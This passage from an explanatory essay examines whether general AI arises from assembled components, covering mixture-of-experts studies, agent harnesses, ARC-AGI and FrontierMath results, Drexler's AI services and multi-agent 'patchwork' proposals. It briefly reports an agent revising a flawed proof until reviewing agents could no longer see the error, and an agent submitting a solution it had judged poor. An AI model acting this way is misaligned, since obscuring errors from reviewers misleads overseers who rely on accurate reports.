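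Lasy and colleagues tested whether each expert covers one subject. For each expert, they identified the 20 features of a text that best predicted when the router would choose it. They then sorted features into about 50 groups by meaning. If an expert covered one subject, its 20 features should fall into one group, while 20 features chosen at random would fall into about 16.6. The averages were 11.3 and 10.8 in the two models, so each expert handles many loosely related or unrelated topics.

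They suggest two reasons. Unrelated topics rarely occur together, so they can share an expert without interfering with each other. Training also penalises a router that overuses some experts, so when a batch of text is mostly about medicine, the router has to spread the medical tokens across all the experts.

The neurons, or small units, inside each expert do show some division by subject. In six models, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, 2026) selected the 6.25% of neurons that contributed most when the model processed a given type of text, such as medicine, mathematics or code. Two samples of the same type shared 58–74% of these neurons, while samples of different types shared 15–24%. Chance would give about 6%. The neurons for one subject were concentrated in certain experts, but those experts also served other subjects,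 which may explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether experts specialise.

The experts are also not separate components, because they are normally trained together with the router and the rest of the network. In one exception, from 2024, Sainbayar Sukhbaatar and colleagues at Meta copied one language model, trained the copies separately on mathematics, code and encyclopedia text, and combined their feed-forward networks as experts. This was partly assembly, but all the experts came from the same general model, and the combined network needed further training to use them.

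### Switching units off

Neurologists learned about the brain from injuries, and researchers can study a network in a similar way by disabling some of its units. To find units to disable, Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues borrowed a test that neuroscientists use to find language areas, which compares responses to sentences with responses to meaningless strings. According to *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025), disabling the units they found significantly impaired performance on language tasks.

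This does not prove that the model has a separate language system. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) objects that a few units with unusually large values may be necessary for almost everything the network does. Disabling them would damage other abilities as well as language. A convincing experiment has to show that other abilities remain intact when language is damaged.

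Abilities that seem different can also share units in a language model, which would not happen if each were a separately built module. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) examined theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, in 20 models. Disabling the units most involved in theory of mind generally also reduced performance on pragmatic tasks, which require understanding what a speaker means beyond the literal words. This makes sense because a listener who hears "It's cold in here" has to guess whether the speaker wants the window closed.

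### A shared workspace

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) summarises research by Gurnee and colleagues for general readers. They found that language models are divided by type of processing instead of by subject. They compare this to a theory about the brain in which many specialised processes run unconsciously and a small shared workspace makes selected information available to all of them.

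Researchers looked for patterns of activity that make a model more likely to produce a particular word, immediately or later. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the pattern for "spider" appeared in its middle layers, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing that pattern with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

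One pattern can also serve several tasks. Replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to those for China. In 192 such trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the replacement produced the expected answer 76 times, and 101 times when the researchers doubled the strength of the new pattern. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.

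The researchers then suppressed the most active patterns of this kind at each token. In the strongest version of the experiment, accuracy on questions that needed two reasoning steps, like the one about the spider, fell almost to zero. The model could still answer multiple-choice questions, judge whether a review was positive and find an answer in a supplied passage about as well as before. Its accuracy on school arithmetic problems fell much less when it wrote out its working, presumably because the written steps replaced some of what the workspace does.

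These results are good evidence for a workspace that many tasks share and that some kinds of reasoning need, but they provide less evidence about the processing outside it. Gurnee and colleagues state that they have not shown this remaining processing to consist of separate modules with specific functions, and that their method finds the workspace only approximately. Like the multiple-demand network in the human brain, the workspace serves many kinds of task. It developed during training without anyone designing it.

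### Societies of thought

Reasoning models show another kind of division in the text they write before answering. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared two reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families on 8,262 problems. The reasoning models' text more often contained questions and answers, changes of perspective and reconciliation of conflicting views. After adjusting for length, text from DeepSeek-R1 was about 35 percentage points more likely than text from its ordinary counterpart to include questions that the model then answered.

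In a separate experiment, Kim and colleagues rewarded small models only for correct answers in the proper format, and the models began to produce this kind of internal dialogue. Models first trained on examples of dialogue improved faster than those first trained on monologues, especially early on.

The dialogue resembles the mind described in Minsky's *The Society of Mind*, which Kim and colleagues cite. But the same weights produce every voice, so an engineer can't replace the sceptical voice with one from another company. It is also uncertain how far the voices represent distinct perspectives, because another language model identified most of them. Its ratings of conversational behaviour agreed fairly well with a human rater's (0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement), but people may also see more conversation in a text than is there. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that text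 in the form of a discussion helps these models to reason.

### How to count the parts

GPT-3 can correctly be called either a single system or an enormously complex one, because it is one network with 96 blocks, 9,216 sets of attention scores and 175 billion weights. The assembly claim concerns components that engineers can build, test and replace separately, and by that definition the trained network is usually one component. The specialised neurons and the workspace are real divisions, but training produced them inside the network.

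Some base models contain more than one component. In 2023 Haotian Liu and colleagues built LLaVA, which answers questions about pictures, by connecting an existing image network to an existing language model through a small trained layer. They then trained the language model further to use the images. LLaVA is a successful assembly, but it has two large parts rather than hundreds.

A finished product has further pieces, and the parts of the running system are easy to confuse with the tools developers used to make it. A simple test is whether deleting a piece today could change the next answer.

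| Piece | What it does | Part of the running system? |
|---|---|---|
| **Data filter** | Removes poor text before training | No |
| **Reward model** | Scores answers during training | Usually no |
| **Tokeniser** | Splits text into tokens | Yes |
| **Base model** | Produces the answer | Yes |
| **Safety classifier** | Checks requests or answers for dangerous content | Yes, where the product uses one |
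| **Router between models** | Sends each request to a suitable model | Yes, where the product uses one |

A router between models is different from the router inside a mixture-of-experts model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, a router sent easy questions to a fast model and harder ones to a slower reasoning model. Both were general models, so even this router divided questions by difficulty, not by subject. Counting this way, a chatbot might have five or ten components, not including the tools and control loops that make it an agent, but most of its breadth comes from one or two of those components.

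Narrow AI is more important in building large language models than in running them. GPT-3's developers, for instance, trained a small classifier to recognise high-quality web pages and used it to select training text. Such programs are indispensable during development, but the finished model runs without them.

The same distinction applies to a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that supporters of Hanson's view have cited. In a March 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Altman said that OpenAI was good at "finding a lot of small wins and multiplying them together". He said the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-4 might look like one change from outside but involved hundreds of complicated things, including how the company collected and cleaned data, trained the model and designed its architecture. If 100 improvements each make a system 2% better and the gains multiply, the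 system becomes about 7.2 times better (1.02¹⁰⁰).

This supports Hanson's expectation that AI improves through many small innovations, but not the assembly claim, since a hundred improvements to a training process can still produce one network. Altman also heads the company, which has not published the details needed to check his account. Sceptics reply that the central idea of the transformer was simple, that much of GPT-4's advantage came from additional computation, and that the first system to reach a new level often contains complications that later systems do not need. An ablation, which leaves out one improvement at a time, could settle the matter, but each trial on a model of GPT-4's size would require another very expensive training run.

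## The software around the model in AI agents

On its own, a base model only turns text into more text. It can't open a file, run a program or keep anything from one conversation to the next. An AI agent, which pursues a goal through a series of actions, gets these abilities from its harness (also called a scaffold), the software that gives the model instructions, tools, memory and a control loop. Engineers can change either the harness or the model without changing the other, so agents allow much cleaner swap tests than Watson or the brain.

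### A coding agent at work

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent why the navigation app shows the wrong arrival time on trips that cross a time zone. The harness first assembles the text to send to the model: general instructions from the agent's maker, notes about the project, descriptions of the available tools, and the request itself. Shorter notes sometimes work better. In February 2026, OpenAI engineers described a product of about a million lines of code that agents had written. One large instruction file had worked badly, so the engineers replaced it with about 100 lines that mostly pointed to other documents.

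The model replies by requesting a tool, perhaps a search of the code for "arrival time". The harness runs the search and adds the results to the conversation, and the model requests its next action. This cycle is the control loop, and it usually ends when the model answers without requesting a tool. The simplest harnesses, such as ReAct, consist of little more than this loop. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, describes OpenAI's Codex as a similar loop with a more sophisticated file editor.

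Anthropic's Claude Code also runs a simple loop, but its main agent can start sub-agents, each with its own task and conversation. In the navigation app, a sub-agent might read forty files that mention dates and report that only three matter. Anthropic's engineers wrote in September 2025 that a sub-agent may use tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000.

Short summaries help because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. If every step adds 2,000 tokens, a 200,000-token window is full after 100 steps. Many harnesses then use compaction, in which the model summarises the conversation so far and continues from the summary. Files provide a longer-lasting memory. In an experiment Anthropic described in November 2025, an agent began a web application by listing more than 200 features, all marked as failing. In later sessions,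 the agent started with no memory of earlier ones, so it read the list and a progress file to find out what remained.

The last part is checking what the agent does. After the agent edits the code, it runs the app's tests, and the harness returns any failures to the model. The harness may also ask the developer for permission before running a risky command.

Programmers wrote most of the tools in this example for their own use, long before agents existed. An agent with access to a command line can call hundreds of these tools, including search programs, compilers and test runners, which fits the assembly claim quite well. But one general model chooses among them, interprets their output and writes the repair. The harness has perhaps seven kinds of parts, most of them ordinary software.

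### Two swap tests on unfamiliar games

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces a benchmark of turn-based games without instructions, in which a player must discover both the rules and the goal. It comes from ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests AI systems on unfamiliar problems. People can solve all the games. The score compares a player's number of actions with a human baseline, so wasted moves lower the score even when the player finishes the game.

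Under ARC Prize's Standard harness, the best model at the March 2026 release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. Changing only the model raised the score by about 62 points in six months.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also gives results for the opposite swap, in which Astra stays the same and the harness changes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the features a model's developer designed for managing long conversations. The reasoning effort setting controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

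| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| **Maximum** | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| **Extra high** | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| **High** | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| **Medium** | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| **Low** | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| **None** | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. It also cost less with the adapter at every effort setting. At maximum effort, the cost fell from $26,098 to $17,332.

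For Astra, the Provider Adapter preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, in a form outsiders can't read, and uses compaction when the conversation grows long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained in July why both matter. In ARC Prize's official harness, an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, lost its private reasoning after every action. It could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also discarded the oldest messages.

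Preserving the reasoning is, strictly speaking, a change of architecture, because it gives information a new route from one step to the next. Compaction is a small extra component, and neither contains any knowledge of the games.

OpenAI's July test roughly completes the swap-test table. On the public games, Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% with both settings on, a gain of 25 points. Astra, the stronger model, gained about 36 points from the change of harness, rising from 62.7% to 98.6% at maximum effort. The difference between these gains, about 11 points, is an unreliable measure of the interaction between model and harness, because Astra's scores come from a different, semi-private set of games and no score can exceed 100%. But changing either the model or the harness made a large difference on its own.

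ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure because the Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model has to choose what to write in its notes, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to win under these conditions. The 99.9% measures how well Astra performs with its developer's own harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that news coverage, including its own, had set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness.

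OpenAI objects that it trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning and deploys them that way in ChatGPT and Codex. The objection is fair, because even a uniform harness can suit some models better than others. The Standard harness is better for comparing models, but the Provider Adapter is probably better for predicting what a customer's agent will do.

Harnesses that people tailor to particular games can fail on others. The Decoder reports a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-built harness, scored 97.1% on a game the harness's builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. More general harnesses might do better. The vendor of Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building agents, claims a score of 99.95% with Claude Opus 5 by its own measurement, compared with that model's 30.16% on the leaderboard.

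A model can also build parts of its harness during a task. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes software that lets a model store memories, write reusable skills and revise its own instructions. Astra wrote tools for individual games when ARC Prize gave it a place to run code. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and another for predicting patrols. The general system produced these narrow components, which reverses the order in the assembly claim. Voss objects that a collection of narrow programs is not general unless something in the system can produce another. That objection doesn't apply here, because the model can write new programs.

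None of this makes Astra an AGI, and ARC Prize does not say it is. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most work lacks.

### Whether newer models absorb the gains

If better models soon match what an older model achieved with an elaborate harness, the harness was a temporary substitute for the model's own ability. One example is ARC-AGI-2, an earlier ARC Prize test in which each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says the defining theme of work on ARC puzzles in 2025 was the refinement loop, which repeatedly uses feedback to improve a candidate solution.

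Land (2026), working alone with help from AI tools, built the system described in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*. The system attempts each puzzle up to 29 separate times, using three commercial models. Some attempts treat the grids as text, others use a picture, and others write a program to carry out the puzzle's rule. Three GPT-5.2 judges then read every attempt with its reasoning, and each picks a first and second choice of answer. A first choice earns two points and a second choice one, and the system submits the two answers with the most points.

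In February 2026, ARC Prize announced that this system had scored 72.9% at $38.99 per puzzle. GPT-5.2 alone had scored 52.9%, 20 points lower, at $1.90 per puzzle, about a twentieth of the cost. Claude Opus 4.5 alone had scored 37.6%.

Of the 167 answers to the public puzzles, where Land could inspect the results, the judges got seven right that a majority vote would have missed. In one of these cases, 20 attempts gave one of two wrong answers and only one attempt was right. The judges got one more right by combining parts of failed attempts into a new answer. At least one attempt was correct in 86% of cases, and the complete system got 77% right, so producing varied attempts probably contributed more than judging them. Land did not run full ablations, because each would have cost about $2,400.

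Models caught up within weeks. On 19 February Google announced Gemini 3.1 Pro with a score of 77.1%. Land had expected this, writing that newer models were already narrowing the gap at a fraction of the cost. He described his contribution as the pattern of varied attempts and careful judging rather than the score.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a much harder test. A mathematician who contributed to the test writes in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) that the task was to invent problems suitable for a professional mathematician, an advanced postdoc or an exceptionally gifted graduate student. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) presents a Google system that is normally a workbench for mathematicians. A coordinating agent divides a project into strands of work, and specialised agents search the literature, write code, attempt proofs and review one another's results. They share files,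 and the system keeps a record of failed approaches.

This harness solved 23 of 48 Tier 4 problems, or 48%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it runs on, had scored 19%. Epoch AI ran the test without showing Google the problems. Epoch AI normally limits how many tokens a system can use, but Google's system had no such limit and could spend up to 48 hours on each problem, so some of the 29-point gain may come from extra computation.

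| Test | Assembled system | Best single model inside it | Later model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ARC-AGI-2** | 72.9% (Land) | 52.9% (GPT-5.2) | 77.1% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| **FrontierMath Tier 4** | 48% (Zheng and colleagues) | 19% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, corrected problems) |

Astra's score came about four months after Google's, and the two are not strictly comparable. Between the two, Epoch AI found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and issued a corrected set with 43 problems in Tier 4. Google's system may have lost points for correct answers to faulty problems, but the corrections alone are unlikely to explain a difference of almost 50 points.

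Developers can build a harness's gains into a model by training it to do what the harness used to make it do. In 2022, researchers found that models solved more problems when a prompt led them to write out intermediate steps. Reasoning models now do this without such a prompt. A developer may also run several attempts in parallel behind a single product name, in which case the harness still exists but users don't see it.

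Some functions can't move into the model. However capable it becomes, it will still need other software to run the navigation app's tests or read a file that changed this morning. Other software can also be worth using for a temporary gain. A laboratory that needed the best available answers in early February 2026 had good reason to use Land's system, even though a single model overtook it later that month.

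### When a better harness made no difference

METR measures an agent's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the agent completes 50% of the time. It normally uses two general-purpose harnesses, a simple loop called ReAct and a more elaborate harness called Triframe. Before each action in Triframe, one sub-agent gives strategic advice, several propose actions, and others rate the proposals. Triframe then carries out the highest-rated action.

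Many people suspected that METR was underestimating the models by not using the companies' own products, so in February 2026 METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 in both Claude Code and ReAct, and GPT-5 in both Codex and Triframe. It then resampled its results many times to see how often each harness came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, while Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

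METR checked whether Claude Code had run out of tokens, but raising its budget from 8 million to 32 million hardly changed the result. The products may also have been at a disadvantage because their makers designed them for people who check in regularly, whereas METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help, even though there was no user. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code found at the last step of its plan that its solution was poor, but submitted it anyway.

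The best harness may also depend on the model. In METR's preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 did better with Triframe. Extra machinery doesn't always help. ARC Prize (2026) reports that one of three prize-winning entries in its ARC-AGI-3 competition got its top score with all of its extra machinery switched off.

These results seem to conflict with Astra's rise from 62.7% to 99.9%. One explanation is that changing the harness helps most when the model was missing something it needs. The Standard harness loses any reasoning the model doesn't write down, and restoring that reasoning helps a great deal. METR's harnesses already supplied tools and returned the results of each action, so more elaborate planning and rating had less to improve.

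### The coordination-layer hypothesis

Chang (2026) argues in *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* that the missing part of AGI lies outside the model. He describes a language model as a store of learned patterns that works quickly and automatically. He thinks training it to reason at length makes it better at imitating deliberation but doesn't supply the control that real deliberation needs. For that control, he proposes a separate layer with four levels.

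1. Semantic anchoring uses instructions and examples to bring out the patterns that the task needs.
2. Verification checks whether the reasoning supports the answer.
3. Persistence records decisions and the reasons for them, so that the system can return to an earlier state.
4. Governance coordinates agents and decides when to answer, revise or refuse.

For the first level, Chang proposes a score, S = ρ − d − γ log k. Here ρ is how strongly the examples support a pattern, d is how unstable the result is when the wording changes, k is the number of examples, and γ sets the penalty for adding more. The model follows either the pattern in the examples or its usual habit, whichever scores higher. In one demonstration, two examples that used a minus sign to mean addition made every model he tested answer 11 to "8 − 3".

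With invented values of 0.9 for ρ, 0.2 for d and 0.1 for γ, two examples give a score of about 0.63. With 100 examples that add no further support, the score falls to about 0.24. The model would therefore follow two examples over a habit with a score of 0.4, but would follow the habit over 100 examples. Chang concedes that the theory describes behaviour but does not predict it precisely.

Chang (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, implements the verification level with a judge that doesn't know the correct answer. The judge rejects a response if the reasoning contradicts itself, fails to support the conclusion, or defers to a user's hint. The model then tries again with more sceptical instructions and must set out its assumptions in more detail. On a set of mathematics problems with false hints, GPT-5.1 adopted the hint 11.4% of the time,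 and Chang's full system reduced this to zero. But the judge accepts wrong arguments if they are consistent, and repeated attempts did not solve the problem for the much weaker GPT-3.5.

Chang's hypothesis depends on causal reasoning, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl divides into three levels. An association question is whether people who take a drug are healthier. An intervention question is what would happen if doctors gave it to everyone. A counterfactual question is whether a particular patient who took it and died would have lived without it. *CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang et al., 2026) provides 5,147 test cases across these levels. It measures Utility, the share of valid claims that a model accepts, separately from Safety, the share of invalid claims that the model rejects.

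On a subset of these cases, leading models scored at least 96% on Safety for association. For counterfactuals, GPT-4-Turbo scored 75% and the newer GPT-5.2 only 20%. Chang predicts that neither scaling nor training on reasoning will bring the two scores within 10 points of each other without an external coordination layer. A model that did so without the layer would refute his central claim. He also predicts that adding the layer to an unchanged model should close most of the gap.

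Chang deserves credit for saying what would prove him wrong, but the test has weaknesses. A model that rejected every counterfactual claim would have a Safety of 100% and would technically refute him, so the criterion should include Utility. GPT-5.2 did badly mainly because it answered "conditional" in 92% of counterfactual cases, rather than "valid" or "invalid". A little training against hedging might change that without improving its causal reasoning. Chang also co-authored the benchmark, so he helped produce the hypothesis, the remedy and the test.

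Other work confirms this weakness. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) reports that, on another test, leading models score close to the maximum on questions of association but fall well short on interventions and counterfactuals. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested six models on open-ended counterfactual questions. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did best, but all six were far from perfect. Neither result shows that a coordination layer would fix the weakness.

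The Provider Adapter result supports Chang in one respect, since preserving information between steps greatly improved Astra's performance without a change of model. But this took two settings and involved no debate between agents and no judge. The elaborate systems that most resemble his proposal, Land's judges and Google's reviewing agents, produced gains that later models soon matched. Zheng and colleagues also found that reviewing agents can fail, because an agent unable to repair a flawed proof sometimes revised it until the reviewers could no longer see the error.

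The absorption pattern therefore casts doubt on Chang's prediction but doesn't refute it. Both examples come from puzzles and mathematics problems with definite answers, which developers can use directly in training. Counterfactual questions often lack such answers, and pressure from a user can make it harder for a model to stick to the right one. Models may therefore take longer to learn to do without a harness on such questions. Chang's figures stop at GPT-5.2, so a fair test would give newer models the same counterfactual cases, with and without his layer, and count both the valid claims they accept and the invalid ones they reject.

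## General capability spread across many AI systems

An AI agent usually depends on one general model, even when its harness starts sub-agents. General ability might instead come from many AI systems that different organisations build, run and sell to one another. The industry as a whole could then fit the description of artificial general intelligence as an assembly of software components, even if no single product did.

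### Drexler's AI services

The best-known version of this idea comes from the engineer K. Eric Drexler, whose *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) objected that researchers usually pictured advanced AI as a single mind with goals of its own. Drexler started from the tasks AI systems perform for people. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* explains that a service, in Drexler's sense, does a particular task with limits on its results, resources and time. A translation program qualifies because it stops once it has translated the page it was given, while an agent instructed to make its owner as rich as possible does not, because its work has no natural end.

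Developing AI is also a collection of tasks, such as choosing a network design, preparing data and testing the result. If developers automate these, they have a service that creates other services. Drexler (2019) concludes in the slides *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* that "automated service development is general intelligence". Such a service would also meet Voss's objection to collections of narrow programs.

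Drexler expected the services to stay fairly narrow because most specialised fields have little to do with one another. A chemical company needs organic chemistry, mechanical engineering, financial management and customer relations. Different people learn these in parallel, and the managers who coordinate their work need to know only a little of each. In Simon's terms, Drexler thinks knowledge is nearly decomposable. He adds that one opaque system doing all four jobs would have to reproduce the same divisions internally.

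### Routing a request

Drexler explains how narrow services could handle any request by picturing all possible tasks as a space in which similar tasks lie close together. Each service covers a region of this space like a tile, and broader services are larger tiles. In practice, a neural network could give each task and service a position, written as a list of numbers, and a router could send each task to the nearest service.

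Suppose a law firm has two services, one for translating French and one for reviewing English contracts. Each position in this example has two numbers, though real systems use up to thousands. The first number indicates how much a request involves translation, and the second how much it involves contract law. If each position has a length of about 1, the router can measure the similarity between two positions by multiplying their corresponding numbers and adding the results.

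| Request | Position | Similarity to translation (1, 0) | Similarity to contract review (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Translate a French menu** | (0.98, 0.20) | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| **Check an English lease** | (0.14, 0.99) | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| **Check a French lease** | (0.71, 0.70) | 0.71 | 0.70 |

If the router requires a similarity of at least 0.8, the first two requests each have a clear match, but the French lease has none. The router could send the lease to the translator and then to the contract reviewer. But French law distinguishes *résiliation*, which ends a contract from now on, from *résolution*, which can undo it from the start. A translator might write "termination" for both, leaving the contract reviewer unable to tell them apart.

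Drexler's other solution is to send the request to a service that develops new services. That service might train a reviewer of French contracts, with a position near (0.71, 0.71). The first customer would wait longer and pay more, but the next French lease would have a closely matched reviewer. Drexler also imagines a slower, broader layer behind this one, which would research new network designs and training methods when the ordinary development service failed.

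Finding the nearest service is easy, since Drexler cites an algorithm that searches more than ten million positions within milliseconds. Ensuring that a nearby service can do the job is much harder, because two tasks can have similar descriptions but need quite different skills. Drexler proposes training the positions so that distance predicts performance, which requires somebody to measure performance on a great many tasks first.

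### What language models changed

*Reframing Superintelligence* appeared in January 2019, a month before OpenAI's paper on GPT-2. Drexler wrote that it was hard to imagine what generalisation by a single system across all human knowledge could mean. He thought it would be surprising if one network design were best for playing Go, identifying faces and translating French. He also took mixture-of-experts models as a sign that networks learn to divide their work among specialists without being programmed to. Single models now translate, describe pictures and write programs, and the expert subnetworks in later models each handled many loosely related topics.

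In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler judged that his abstract model still fitted reality "quite well", although language models were very different from anything he had anticipated. His more recent essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* describes AI as a resource rather than a thing, and reports that systems with many components, centred on orchestration, have become dominant. In *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything*, Drexler (2025) argues that our intuitions about intelligence come from evolved minds, and that AI differs from such minds.

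Drexler's model can fit language models well even though he didn't foresee them, because the definition of a service limits the task and not the system's knowledge. A general model that answers one question for a cent and then stops is providing a service. Drexler allowed for this in 2019, when he wrote that a translation service might safely use broad knowledge of the world. His account of how people would use AI has therefore held up better than his expectation that broad abilities would come from narrower components, which is the part the assembly claim depends on.

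### Why integrated agents may win

Gwern Branwen's 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* had already argued that systems that act would beat systems that only give answers, because a person who has to approve each step slows everything down. An agent can also decide which data to collect, which experiments to run and how to use its computing time, so it may learn better as well as act faster. In 2019, the AI researcher Richard Ngo raised a related doubt about Drexler's report, suggesting that an integrated agent may do long-term, open-ended work better than a set of bounded services because such work draws on many skills at once.

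*Agenty AGI How Tempting* (2022) examines when AI services stop being enough. A company has expertise in more fields than any person, but it already stretches the idea of a service. Its author, who invests in many companies rather than managing them, tends to reward those that maximise their expected future profits and doesn't try hard to predict their research spending. This approach breaks the resource limits that Drexler wants for safe AI services. Someone who wanted an AI to run investments in the same way would have a reason to prefer an open-ended agent.

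Coding agents partly support both Branwen's and Drexler's views. As Branwen would expect, they choose their own actions for hours and have all the relevant skills in one model. They also fit Drexler's view, because they work on a task that a person sets, within a budget, and stop at the end. So far, single models with many skills have prevailed over collections of specialized ones, but most commercial uses still have these limits on task, budget and duration.

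### The patchwork hypothesis

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork", a network of agents with complementary skills that has general ability even though no single agent does. An agent that can't do a task delegates it to one with the right skill or tools. If no agent can do it alone, they divide the task or collaborate on it. Working together could help the agents get around the limits of any one system, such as its context window, training data or access to tools.

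Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a group of agents producing a financial report. Agent A, the orchestrator, asks Agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings, Agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends, and Agent A combines the results into a summary. They conclude that the group can do financial analysis although none of its members can do it alone.

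The conclusion follows only because each agent in the example has a different tool. A single agent with a search engine, a document reader and a place to run code could write the same report, and current agents often have all three. The example shows that agents can divide such work, but not that they need to.

Agents from different companies can cooperate only if they share interfaces. Two such standards are the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect models to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol, which lets agents find one another and exchange tasks. Tomašev and colleagues think such standards may matter as much as the skills of individual agents. If connecting a new agent takes almost no effort, the network could grow faster than the safeguards around it. However, a protocol mainly specifies how messages travel and what form they take, so a correctly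 formatted message can still contain a wrong figure, as in the failures that Paul and Nandy collected.

The transition to AGI could be gradual, as the network accumulates skills, or sudden, if somebody introduced an orchestrator that was much better at dividing tasks and choosing agents and tools for them. The sudden transition would come from a change in architecture, with the same agents coordinated better. Tomašev and colleagues also consider a patchwork with no orchestrator, in which agents find one another through directories and buy the skills they lack. People could also belong to the network, which would be an AGI in a weaker sense if it set its own objectives and hired humans only for narrow or physical jobs.

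No laboratory could test such a system before release the way it tests a model. Tomašev and colleagues suggest recognising one by whether the network routinely solves tasks that none of its members can solve alone, and whether those tasks cover enough kinds of thinking to count as general. A regulator might track the hardest tasks that groups of agents complete, how often new collaborations produce new abilities, and whether some agents form stable clusters that exchange a lot of information.

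This criterion is sensible, but "alone" needs a careful definition. If an agent solves a task 30% of the time, five independent copies will produce at least one correct solution about 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). If the group can reliably recognise the correct solution, it seems to have an ability that its members lack, but a single agent would do just as well with five attempts. A fair test must therefore give the single agent the same tools, time and computing power as the group.

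Part of the case for a patchwork is also already out of date. Tomašev and colleagues say that most models have a time horizon below three hours on software tasks. In 2026, METR estimated horizons of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which is the longest horizon METR trusts its current tasks to measure. A single agent with a longer horizon has less need for other agents, though using something else may still be cheaper.

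### When a specialist is cheaper

Tomašev and colleagues' economic argument applies even if individual agents are capable. They say a leading model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough. Even if leading models became cheap, specialised ones might still be slightly cheaper. The researchers therefore expect a market of many specialised agents, with progress coming largely from better systems for choosing among them.

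Whether a specialist model saves money depends on the cost of mistakes. Suppose a general model costs $1.00 per task and gets 95% right, while a specialist costs $0.05 and gets 90% right. If each mistake costs $10 to fix, the average total per task is $1.50 for the general model and $1.05 for the specialist. If each mistake costs $40, the totals are $3.00 and $4.05. The specialist is cheaper when a mistake costs less than $19, and the general model is cheaper above that.

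The specialist's savings must also cover the cost of building it. If it costs $100,000 to build and saves $0.45 per task, it needs about 222,000 tasks to break even. A specialist for invoices would easily reach that volume, but one for medieval Georgian land records would not. A general model spreads its development cost over every subject, so its advantage is greatest on the many rare tasks that a system must handle to count as general.

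The cheaper alternative is often another general model, as when ChatGPT's router sent easy questions to a faster one. Price differences are a good reason to run several models, but those models needn't specialise in subjects such as law or chemistry. *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems* (2026), which studies how to choose models for a team, warns that as general models grow, a router may have fewer true specialists to use. Too much overlap in the models' skills also makes the router harder to train, because few training examples clearly favour one model.

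### Teams against single agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest controlled comparison of agent teams with single agents. It covers 260 combinations of model, task and design, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. The tools and instructions stayed the same, and each team had roughly the same total reasoning budget as a single agent.

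Besides the single agent, the four designs were all teams. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a final step joins their outputs without checking them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns the work and reviews it. In a decentralised team, the agents debate with one another. A hybrid team has an orchestrator and some direct discussion between agents. Three of the benchmarks show how much the results varied.

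| Average success | Financial analysis | Planning in Minecraft | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Single agent** | 34.9% | 56.8% | 52.2% |
| **Independent** | about 55% | 17.0% | 44.4% |
| **Centralised** | 63.1% | 28.2% | 50.6% |
| **Decentralised** | 60.9% | 33.2% | 49.4% |
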